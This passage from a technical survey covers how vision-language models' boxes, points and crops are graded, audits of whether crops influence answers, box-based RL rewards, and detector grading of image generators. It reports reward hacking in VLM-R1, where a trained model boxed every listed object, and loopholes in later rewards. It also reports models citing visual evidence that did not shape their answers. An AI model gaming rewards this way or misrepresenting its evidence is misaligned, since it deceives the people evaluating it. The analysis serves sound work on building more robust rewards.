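A program can only partly check claims about causes. In an example from *CCRV-Bench* (2026), a man is catching a frisbee, and the model must explain what he is doing to it and give one point on the person responsible. A program can check that the point is on the right man, but the point would still pass if the model wrote that he was throwing the frisbee. With video, the model could also give the time span of the frisbee's flight, and a tracker could check whether the frisbee moved toward the man or away from him.

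A box can't mark a hypothetical cause, because the cause isn't in the image. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) includes a question about how nightfall would affect a skateboarder, and requires a chain of causes along with the answer. MiniGPT-4, an older open model, scored 8 for its answer but 0 for its chain because it didn't give one. A program can detect a missing chain, but the paper used model judges to decide whether a chain made sense.

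For mood and intent, a box shows at most which clue the model used. A program can check that a box contains a smiling face, but human raters have to judge whether the person is happy. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) studied a similar judgment: how persuasive images are. Training models on written rationales raised the score for how well their rationales fit the image from 61.5% to 79.3%. But the trained models scored 65.7% on sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence behind those rationales, compared with 75.1% for the untrained models. Their judgments apparently depended less on the evidence they cited.

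### Seeing several candidates and answering about one

Models can also fail to act on what they have seen. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about images with several cars of different colors. A response counted as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant. The main test had 457 ambiguous questions about COCO images, though three of the five models were tested on at most 100 of them.

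The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, the model got the question alone. In the second, it had to list the visible candidates before answering. In the third, it got an image with the objects already marked. In the fourth, it got the same marked image, along with instructions to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, and then decide how to respond. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

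| Model | Question alone | Candidates listed first | Objects marked | Objects marked, plus procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 46.2 | 18.3 | 89.4 |

Marking the objects gave an average of 18.3%, mostly because of Gemini; the other four models averaged 3.9%. Adding the procedure raised the average for all five to 89.4%. The models still handled at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so they weren't asking for clarification every time.

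Despite these results, the models may have been able to reason about several cars. A plain question normally gets a single answer, whereas the procedure made it clear that listing the options or asking for clarification was acceptable, which probably explains some of the gain. The listing condition is better evidence because the models had the candidates in their own output, yet Mistral still gave a single answer to 85% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-5.4 mini to 54.7%.

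If the prompt requires a box and a color for every car, the program can reject an answer that gives only one color when the model's list contains two. The program can't catch this error when the prompt asks for only one box, because a box around a red car is consistent with the answer "red".

Dai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. The five models averaged 26.7% on physical changes. A general instruction to check the evidence raised this to 38.3%. Describing the exact distinction that mattered in each image raised it to 80.0%, but that description depended on human labels. When three of the models had to work out the distinction themselves, they averaged 47.8%, against 86.1% with the human labels. In video, a program could check the time span a model gives for the moment of contact, but a single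 photo may show contact without showing what happened before and after it.

### Whether the region affected the answer

The errors so far all concern what a model concludes from a region, but the region may also have played no part in the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) audits six open models for this problem, all of which can zoom in. To zoom in, a model writes the coordinates of a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the model receives the crop as a new image before it continues.

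They intervened at three levels:

- **Policy:** they turned cropping off and compared accuracy with and without it.
- **Trajectory:** they let the model request crops but replaced every one with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image.
- **Single step:** they kept everything up to one request the same, replaced only the crop that came back, and measured how the model's preference among the answer options changed.

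The table gives the first two results for V*. Except for the last two columns, the numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer | Random-crop runs that hit the limit (%) | Crops per question, real and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
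| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 50.3 | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 84.8 | 2.1 and 9.1 |

DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, but its accuracy was the same with real crops, random crops or none. In one example, it received random noise instead of a close-up of a glove and wrote that the glove was indeed made of a rubber-like material.

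Thyme's similar result is much weaker evidence because the model requested a crop on only about one question in ten, so there were few crops to replace. It also scored 3 points higher with cropping available, though part of that gain may come from the prompt, since the two modes use different instructions.

Much of Qwen3-VL-8B's fall from 91.1% to 30.4% came from a limit of 12 crop requests, so the fall is weaker evidence that the model relied on its crops than it looks. The Qwen models and Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't show what they had requested, so they requested another and got another random crop. A model that reached the limit without answering got no credit, even if it could have answered from the original image.

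Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and told models that reached the limit to answer immediately. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose to 73.0%, recovering 42.6 of the 60.7 points it had lost. The remaining 18.1-point loss is still too large to measure the value of real crops alone. The model scored 84.2% with no cropping at all, so losing them should lower its accuracy by only about 7 points. The other 11 points were probably lost because the series of irrelevant images confused the model.

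The next table covers the other four benchmarks. Each cell shows two changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first is from allowing real crops, and the second is from replacing them with random ones. The second number includes runs that ended without an answer.

| Model | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.4, −0.9 | −0.6, −1.6 | 0.0, +1.3 | −0.2, −0.1 |
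| Pixel Reasoner | −0.4, −3.2 | +4.2, −2.1 | +7.6, −3.6 | +10.0, −15.1 |
| Thyme | +3.6, −0.4 | +4.8, +1.1 | +2.6, −0.6 | +6.3, +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0, −20.8 | −1.6, −28.7 | +6.8, −36.9 | −1.3, −14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +5.0, −37.5 | +3.8, −38.5 | +11.7, −37.4 | −3.7, −21.3 |
| Mini-o3 | +4.8, −56.4 | +5.8, −57.4 | +21.3, −52.6 | +11.9, −50.4 |

Random crops barely changed Pixel Reasoner's score on V* but lowered it by 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. A model may therefore depend on its crops for one benchmark but not another.

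The single-step test avoids the problem of repeated requests. Let g be the probability of the correct option minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. The effect of what the crop showed is

Visual Evidence Gain = g after the real crop − g after a random crop

The text before the crop is identical in both cases, so any difference comes from the image. The table shows the averages on V*, where g can range from −1 to 1.

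| Model | Change in g after a real crop | Change in g after a random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Requests with almost no gain or loss (%) | Requests made when g was already above 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81 | 37 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29 | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56 | 64 |

DeepEyes moved toward the correct answer after a crop, but almost as far when the crop was random. Qwen3-VL-8B did use what its crops showed, with an average gain of 0.55 when g was 0.95 or lower. But it requested most of its crops when it already strongly favored the correct answer, and those crops had almost no effect.

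Wang and colleagues then sorted complete runs by whether the crops had helped and whether the model had stopped in time. Only 7.9% of DeepEyes' runs, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45.0% of Mini-o3's met both conditions. Qwen3-VL-8B's runs that met both added 7.6 points to its accuracy, more than its net gain of 6.9 points from cropping.

In 70.7% of its runs, Qwen3-VL-8B either strongly favored the correct answer before requesting its first crop or moved no closer to that answer after any crop. The audit calls this "calling without looking", which is a little too harsh. The measure counts only movement toward the correct answer, so these runs include some in which a crop misled the model.

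### The earlier test with altered text

Liu, Pan and colleagues found the same insensitivity in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (October 2025). They replaced each crop with one that barely overlapped the original and kept the model's written reasoning unchanged. In a second test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy on V*, in percentage points, for questions where the model used a crop.

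| Model | Wrong crops | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |

Only the effects of the changed text were statistically significant, not those of the wrong crops. But the two changes weren't equally strong, because the mistake in the text pointed to a specific wrong answer, while the wrong crop usually just failed to show the object. The unchanged text may also have contained what the model had learned from the original crop. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the models write new reasoning after each random crop, and accuracy on V* still barely changed for these two models. So information left in the text can't be the main reason the wrong crops had so little effect.

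Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the crops. DeepEyes' crops supported its answer in 50.0% of cases and contained enough information for a correct answer in 59.4%. For Pixel Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on about 90% of these judgments.

The researchers then trained a model to produce small but sufficient crops. Its crops contained enough information 75.9% of the time, yet replacing them with wrong ones lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 points. The drop was statistically significant, but its small size shows that a model can select good evidence and still answer mostly without it.

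### Using a box that did not cause the answer

Wang and colleagues studied crops that the model received as new images. Their results don't directly apply to most of the graders described so far, which use boxes that the model only reports. A box written before the answer may influence it but doesn't give the model a closer view of the region, and a box written after the answer can't have caused it.

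A box can help a reader check an answer even if it had no effect on that answer. Suppose a model guesses from the type of road that the speed limit is 40, and also boxes the speed limit sign. A reader can look inside the box to see whether the sign shows 40, but the box doesn't reveal that the model guessed. On a similar road with a limit of 60, the model might answer 40 again, and its record of boxing signs correctly wouldn't have helped anyone predict the error.

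A region that influences an answer can also make it worse. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, its average Visual Evidence Gain was −0.20, so the real crops moved it further from the correct answer than random crops did.

Other systems do depend on their regions. *VGR* (2025) describes a model that revisits selected image regions as it reasons, and its accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters substituted random regions. A developer can also force this dependence by giving the model only the crop when it answers. Mundra and colleagues tried this with random crops of 512 by 512 pixels. Accuracy was 49.0% when the target was inside the crop and 31.3% when it wasn't, which is slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. But the model loses the surrounding context, which it may need to identify the object the question is about.

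If a model only reports a box, an experimenter could change the image to test whether the answer depends on the box's contents. *VisualFLIP* (2026) uses pairs of images with a small difference that changes the correct answer, such as one more tiger face in a cluttered scene. If a model gives the same answer to both, it didn't make proper use of the part that changed. To apply this test to a reported box, someone has to make a convincing edit and check that it changes the correct answer.

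Accuracy alone can be misleading in such tests. Accuracy fell by about 8 points whether Rahman and colleagues changed the images or the wording of the questions. But the share of reasoning claims that their detectors could confirm fell by 18.2 points when the images changed and by only 3.1 points when the wording did.

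## Using the grade as a training signal

A program that scores boxes can also help train the model that draws them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. Loopholes in the scoring rule matter more here than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score.

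Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, applied a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to boxes. For the task of finding one described object, it works like this:

1. The model responds to the same image and prompt eight times, with some randomness.
2. A program extracts the box from each response. The reward is the IoU with the reference box, plus 1 if the response follows the required format.
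3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

   Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A limit on the size of each step keeps training stable, and an optional penalty, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior.

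The model learns only from differences in reward within the group, so if all eight responses get the same reward, it learns nothing from that image. A strict IoU threshold therefore gives no guidance on hard images where every sampled box fails, which is why many rewards give partial credit for near misses. In PointRL, Su and colleagues lower a point's score smoothly with its distance from the target, but cap the score of any point outside the target region. A point 20 pixels outside would score 0.88 without the cap, but scores 0.70, 0.55 or 0.35 with it, depending on how precisely the annotation outlines the target.

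### A combined reward for three responses

Lu and colleagues trained their document model to box its evidence while reasoning and then answer. Their reward combines the two parts:

R = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × B

A is 1 if the answer appears inside the required tags and a model judge finds that it matches the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. B is the box score, from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the program can't read the list of boxes. The reward has no separate term for format, but a badly formatted answer or box list loses its share of the reward.

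Suppose a question has its evidence in one table, and the model gives three responses, all in the right format.

| Response | A | B | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, box on the table | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.98 |
| Right answer, box on an unrelated paragraph | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.39 |
| Wrong answer, box on the table | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.34. If the box list in the first response had been unreadable, its reward would have dropped to 0.8.

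The second response has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, including its wrong box. Standard GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so it can't reward the answer and penalize the box separately. With equal weights of 0.5, the second and third responses would both score 0.5 and have an advantage of −0.71. The second response's wrong box and right answer would then both become less likely.

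### Reward hacking in VLM-R1

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Shen and colleagues encountered it when they moved from finding one object to detecting several. The prompt listed descriptions of objects, including one to three taken from other training examples, and the model had to box only those present in the image.

The reward was mean average precision (mAP), computed with the standard COCO evaluation program, which leaves out any class with no annotated object in the image. If the prompt lists a dog, a bicycle and a kite but the image shows only a dog, boxes labeled "bicycle" or "kite" don't lower the reward. Because the model could misjudge which objects were present, its best strategy was to box everything on the list. It learned to do this, often repeating the same boxes, and its responses grew much longer, especially in training without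 the KL penalty.

The fix was to multiply mAP by a factor that falls when the model returns too many boxes:

Factor = min(1, number of reference boxes / number of returned boxes)

If the model returns eight boxes for an image with two reference boxes, the factor is 0.25. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The COCO test used a subset of the data and listed all 80 classes in every prompt, so boxes for absent objects counted as errors. OVDEval is a harder detection benchmark that includes misleading descriptions.

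| Reward used in training | COCO mAP | COCO recall | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 | 11.4 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP × factor | 21.1 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on plain mAP lowered the model's mAP, and its precision on COCO fell from 56.1% to 46.0%. When the reward included the factor, precision rose to 67.3% according to the paper's tables, or 57.6% according to its text. The model also began to write down which objects were present before boxing them.

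The factor doesn't fully close the loophole. If an image shows two dogs and the model finds only one, it can add a box for an absent kite without penalty, because the total is still two and the evaluation program ignores the kite. The training data also mattered. A model trained on COCO's simple class names reached an mAP of 12.6, compared with 21.1 for the one trained on full descriptions.

### Safeguards in later rewards

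Later projects added other safeguards. These projects include the document model, PointRL, a general detection model in *Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and a medical model in *MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Problem | Safeguard | Does an ablation show that it helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Duplicate boxes each earn credit | One-to-one matching and a penalty for a wrong number of boxes | Yes for the penalty, not for the matching |
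| Sun and colleagues | Too many boxes, or missed objects | Two factors that shrink the reward | Not tested separately from the rest of the reward |
| Deria and colleagues | No reference box to compare with | A constant reward of 0.5 | No |
| Su and colleagues | Copying a point given in the prompt | A cap of 0.25 on the reward | Only in combination with other changes |

One-to-one matching alone does not penalize unmatched boxes. When Lu and colleagues removed their penalty, the model produced the many near-duplicate boxes described earlier. Its answer accuracy on BBox-DocVQA also fell from 76.0% to 34.6%, partly because some responses became so long that they never reached an answer.

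Their box score for a page, with n returned boxes and m reference boxes, is

B = share of matched pairs with an IoU above 0.5 − |n − m| / n

Suppose a page has four reference boxes. Three perfect boxes score 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Adding a useless fourth box raises the score to 0.75, because three of the four pairs pass and the penalty disappears. A model that has found too few boxes can therefore raise its score by guessing, as long as its total doesn't exceed the number of reference boxes.

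*Artemis* has a similar weakness. One of its two factors is the smaller box count divided by the larger, so it rises from 0.75 to 1 when the model adds that useless fourth box. The other factor penalizes unmatched references. Box F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.75, but it makes up only a third of the score before the factors apply.

*Artemis* also rewards boxes that the model lists while reasoning. This part of the reward has no penalty for extra boxes. Sun and colleagues noticed that the model tended to list many candidates, so they gave credit only to boxes with an IoU of at least 0.8 and a closely matching label.

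Images with no target are harder to handle because a predicted box has nothing to overlap with. *MedMO* gives every response to such an image a box reward of 0.5. A response that marks ten lesions on a healthy scan gets the same box reward as one that marks none, so the box reward doesn't teach the model not to mark healthy scans. The penalty for extra boxes is also 0 by default. When there is a lesion, an empty list gets 0, while even a poor guess usually earns some reward. The box reward therefore never favors an empty list, although *MedMO*'s other rewards, such as the one for correct labels, may discourage some false alarms.

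Even quite poor guesses can earn partial credit. *MedMO* combines the distance between box coordinates with generalized IoU, a version of IoU that distinguishes near misses from distant ones when boxes don't overlap. Suppose the only reference box, drawn around a lesion, runs from 700 to 800 pixels in both directions, and the model draws a box of the same size 200 pixels to the left. The boxes don't touch, but the guess scores 0.68 under the formula in the paper's appendix. Partial credit helps a model improve when it is far from the target, but 0.68 is generous for a box that misses the lesion entirely.

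For healthy scans, a reward of 1 for an empty list and 0 for anything else would at least separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The training set would need to limit the share of healthy scans, since a model that sees too many could learn to return an empty list for every scan.

Deria and colleagues compared their model before and after adding the box reward. Mean IoU rose from 8.8% to 13.3% on chest X-rays, but only from 38.5% to 38.9% on CT lesions and from 54.6% to 55.0% on bacteria. These figures don't measure false alarms on healthy images.

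PointRL's cap discourages a different shortcut, which is repeating a point marked in the prompt. Some prompts mark a point on a person, for example, and ask for that person's face, so repeating the marked point can get a model close to the target. If the model does this and none of its points hits the target, the reward can't exceed 0.25, apart from a small bonus in some versions for moving toward the target. Su and colleagues compared several combinations of reward terms, with one training run each, and the full reward did best, which supports the combination but doesn't show that any particular term helps.

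### Better answers or only better boxes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, tested whether rewarding a model for choosing the right region also improves its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image before answering. Their method, ViRL, adds a region reward to the usual rewards for the answer and format. A crop earns a positive reward if its IoU with the reference region is above a threshold and a negative one if below. Not cropping earns 0.

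The table shows the results on V*. A dash means that the model had stopped zooming in.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Crops that hit the evidence (%) | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 28.2 | 2.65 |
| Answer and format rewards only | 87.6 | – | – |
| Region reward, threshold 0.2 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 1.12 |
| Region reward, threshold 0.5 | 87.9 | – | – |
| Full ViRL | 90.4 | 87.3 | 1.04 |

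Most of the improvement in answers came without any region reward. Rewarding only the answer and format raised accuracy by 16.2 points, and the full method added another 2.8. On V*, 2.8 points is about five questions. The region reward affected the crops much more than the answers. At a threshold of 0.2, about three-quarters of the crops hit the evidence, but the model answered no better than the version that had stopped zooming in.

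The threshold of 0.5 failed because early crops were usually poor and lost reward, so the model learned to avoid cropping altogether. Rewarding every crop made the model zoom in more often without choosing better regions, and its answers often got worse. ViRL starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it during training.

ViRL also addresses correct answers that come with the wrong box. When a response beats its group's average, the update gives extra credit to crops that hit the evidence and less to those that miss. Without this adjustment, answer accuracy was 88.9%, and 78.2% of crops hit the evidence. These figures don't show that the model used its crops, since random crops did little harm to the performance of some zooming models tested earlier.

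*Artemis* shows almost the opposite pattern. Adding the reward for boxes in the reasoning barely improved the accuracy of the final boxes, with accuracy on RefCOCOg rising from 87.1% to 87.3% and mAP on COCO from 30.7 to 31.0. But accuracy on MATHGLANCE, a set of questions about mathematical diagrams, rose from 43.7% to 49.3%. Without detection training, the same reward added only 1.1 points on MATHGLANCE, so the larger gain may also depend on detection training.

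In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of boxes and points, the location reward raised answer accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points on all six benchmarks with boxes, but lowered it slightly on four of the six with points. Together, these results suggest that a region reward can improve answers by a few percentage points, but that rewarding the answers alone is a better first step for someone who only wants better answers.

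PointRL can't settle the question because its main benchmark grades points, not answers in words. Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 56.1% to 65.6% and Qwen3.5-2B's from 25.3% to 56.8%. On counting tasks, which require the right number of points with every point on its target, the 4B model improved from 47.5% to 60.7%. Su and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, so the gains reflect the training data and format as well as the reward.

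### Rewarding agreement between responses

All the rewards so far need reference boxes. For RoadSceneVQA-G, the dataset of traffic questions, Guan and colleagues used a consensus reward, which compares the sampled responses with each other. The idea is that correct boxes tend to recur across samples while mistakes vary. This allows training on unannotated images.

A simple version would score each response by its average box F1 with the other responses. Suppose the model responds four times to an image of eight cars. Three responses box the same five cars, and the fourth correctly boxes all eight.

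| Response | Consensus reward | Advantage | F1 with the true boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars (three responses) | 0.92 | +0.58 | 0.77 |
| All eight cars | 0.77 | −1.73 | 1.00 |

The update makes the only complete response less likely. If all four responses had missed the same three cars, they would have received equal rewards, and the model would have learned nothing from this image. Either way, the reward can't correct an error that most samples share.

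Samples are likely to omit the same cars in crowded scenes, where small or partly hidden ones are hard to see. The model that Guan and colleagues trained to list boxes first missed most of the objects in such scenes. Its boxes improved a little overall during reinforcement learning, so agreement seems to have been a useful guide on average. But a small annotated set is still necessary to check whether the samples agree on the right boxes.

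### Training image generators on detector scores

An image generator can learn from boxes too, but a detector has to supply them. *Flow-GRPO* (Jie Liu, Gongye Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. GenEval uses a detector to check whether an image contains the objects the prompt asks for, in the right numbers, colors and positions.

GRPO needs varied attempts and a probability for each one. A flow-matching image generator normally turns the same starting noise into the same image, so *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness to each step of generation. It then generates a group of images for each prompt, scores them, and trains the generator to favor those that score above the group's average, as GRPO does with boxes.

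The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same templates as the training prompts, and the same detector and rules graded the images in both training and testing. The higher score therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy GenEval, which isn't quite the same as following prompts well.

Without a KL penalty, the model reached a high GenEval score, but separate measures of image quality fell. With the penalty, it reached a similar score and quality stayed close to the original level, but training took longer. In another experiment, the reward came from a model of human preferences instead of a detector. Without the penalty, the image model then produced similar images from different starting noise.

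*GRPO-Guard* (2025) later found that GRPO's limit on step size can fail in these generators. The limit takes effect when the ratio between an image's new and old probabilities moves too far from 1. The ratios were below 1 on average, so updates toward highly rewarded images rarely reached the limit. Rewards kept rising while image quality and agreement with the prompt got worse. *GRPO-Guard* rescales the ratios so that the limit takes effect again, which reduced this over-optimization without relying on a strong KL penalty.

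## Grading generated images with an object detector

GenEval, the score that *Flow-GRPO* used as a reward, began as a benchmark for comparing image generators. CLIPScore, a common automatic grade at the time, measures how similar an image is to its prompt using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It returns a single number, so a low score doesn't show whether, for example, a dog is missing or just the wrong color. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead ran an object detector on each image and applied a separate rule to each thing the prompt asked for.

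GenEval has 553 prompts, all built from templates. Their object names are the 80 COCO classes, because most good detectors are trained to detect them.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | A bench is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a cat | Both are present |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | Exactly four handbags |
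| Color | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | A bicycle is present and red |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cat left of a dog | Both are present, with the cat on the left |
| Two colors | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave | Each object has its own color |

The generator makes four images per prompt, and each image passes or fails. A task's score is the share of its images that pass, and the overall score is the plain average of the six task scores.

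### One prompt from image to verdict

Suppose a generator has drawn an image for "a photo of a cat left of a dog". The program grades it in four steps.

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, returns boxes and masks with confidence values. The program keeps those above 0.3. Say it keeps a cat at 0.95 and a dog at 0.88, and drops a chair at 0.20.
2. The program checks that there is at least one cat and one dog. Extra animals don't matter, since only the counting task limits the number.
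3. It finds the center of each box. The cat's box runs from pixel 100 to 300 horizontally, so its center is at 200. The dog's box runs from 250 to 550, so its center is at 400.
4. It applies the rule for "left of", where x is the center of a box and w is its width:

   x(cat) < x(dog) − 0.1 × (w(cat) + w(dog))

   The right-hand side is 400 − 0.1 × (200 + 300) = 350. Since 200 is less than 350, the image passes.

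The rule includes a 50-pixel margin because generators often draw overlapping objects, which people don't see as beside each other. A cat sitting in front of the dog with its center at 360 would fail. A correct picture would also fail if the detector gave the dog a confidence of only 0.25. The vertical rules use heights in the same way, but the paper's formula for "above" has a sign reversed, so anyone who copies it will need to correct it first.

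Counting needs a higher confidence threshold because the detector tends to return many low-confidence boxes for a group of similar objects. Increasing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.37 to 0.65.

For color, the program crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the mask gray, and has CLIP choose among ten colors. For prompts that name two colored objects, cropping and masking raised kappa to 0.49, from 0.01 when CLIP received the whole image.

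### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images. Two-thirds of the images came from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and the rest were retrieved from a large web dataset. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed.

| Task | GenEval and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.3 | 99.0 |
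| Two objects | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| Color | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Two colors | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| Overall | 83.4 | 87.8 |

On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. Its high agreement on single objects is little evidence that it grades well, because almost all of those images were correct and a program that passed everything would have done as well. Position is the only task on which GenEval agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other.

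The paper describes several limits of the detector. COCO has no class for fingers, so GenEval can count the people in an image but not their fingers. The detector was trained mainly on photographs and makes more mistakes on clip art and other simple drawings. Overlapping objects of the same class can merge into one box, and a mask may fill in a hole in an object, so that CLIP classifies the color of whatever is behind the hole.

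The position rule also has trouble when one object belongs inside the other's box. Suppose a suitcase 300 pixels tall stands under a table 400 pixels tall, both on the same floor. The suitcase's center is 50 pixels lower than the table's, but the rule requires 70, so a correct picture of "a suitcase below a table" fails.

### How detector errors reach the grade

A prompt that asks for several objects gives the detector several chances to miss one. Suppose an image correctly shows five birds and the detector finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The image passes only if the detector finds all five, which happens with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The table gives the percentage of correct images that would pass.

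| Objects in the image | Each found with probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 2 | 81 | 90 | 98 |
| 4 | 66 | 81 | 96 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 | 95 |
| 7 | 48 | 70 | 93 |

GenEval's counts only go up to four, which limits how often missed objects make a correct image fail. The calculation is also a little pessimistic, because a dark or crowded image makes every bird in it harder to find, so the misses cluster in fewer images and more than 59% of the correct ones pass. But the calculation leaves out false detections, which also make correct images fail.

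Misses can also cause false accepts. If the image shows six birds instead of five, the detector finds exactly five of them with probability 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.35, and the wrong image passes. Suppose a generator draws five birds half the time and six the other half. Its true score is 50%, and the program reports a close 47%, but only 62% of the individual verdicts are right. A benchmark average can therefore still be close to correct, but someone who uses each verdict to filter images or reward a generator gets many wrong grades.

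### The gap between GenEval and people grows

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 2023 grader still works on newer generators. They used each of eight generators released since 2022 to make one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, then asked three people whether each image matched its prompt. They repeated this for six of the generators with longer, rewritten prompts, because many recent systems expand a short prompt before generating an image. They collected 23,226 annotations in total and used the majority answer for each image.

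The table shows the results for the original prompts, in percent. The gap is the human score minus the automatic one, calculated before rounding. The last column is explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap expected from a grader that is always 83% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
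| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Developers often claim that a new generator beats the previous best by two or three points, so a 17.7-point error can easily reverse a ranking. GenEval ranked Gemini below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first.

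Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in the images. In COCO, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Bagel drew an obvious dining table that didn't fit this pattern, and the detector labeled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so the image failed. In another of Bagel's images, a toothbrush floats above a bus, as the prompt asked. The detector labeled the toothbrush a bird, perhaps because birds in COCO are often in the sky and toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms and hands.

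These examples show that the detector does fail on newer images, but the growing gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Suppose the grader has always judged 83% of right images and 83% of wrong images correctly, in line with its agreement in 2023. If a share s of a generator's images is right, then

GenEval score = 0.83 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s)

Gap = s − GenEval score = 0.17 × (2s − 1)

When half the images are wrong, the false accepts cancel the false rejects. As generators improve, there are fewer wrong images to accept by mistake, so false rejects outnumber false accepts and the gap grows. The last column of the table applies this formula, which is not in the paper, to each human score. The results are within four points of every published gap, without assuming that the detector got worse. Separating the two causes would require the false-accept and false-reject rates for each generator.

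Human scores also depend on how the question is asked. In the original study, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 57% and IF-XL 72%, which were 7 and 11 points above their GenEval scores. In the 2025 study, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 42.5%. The two studies used different questions and image samples.

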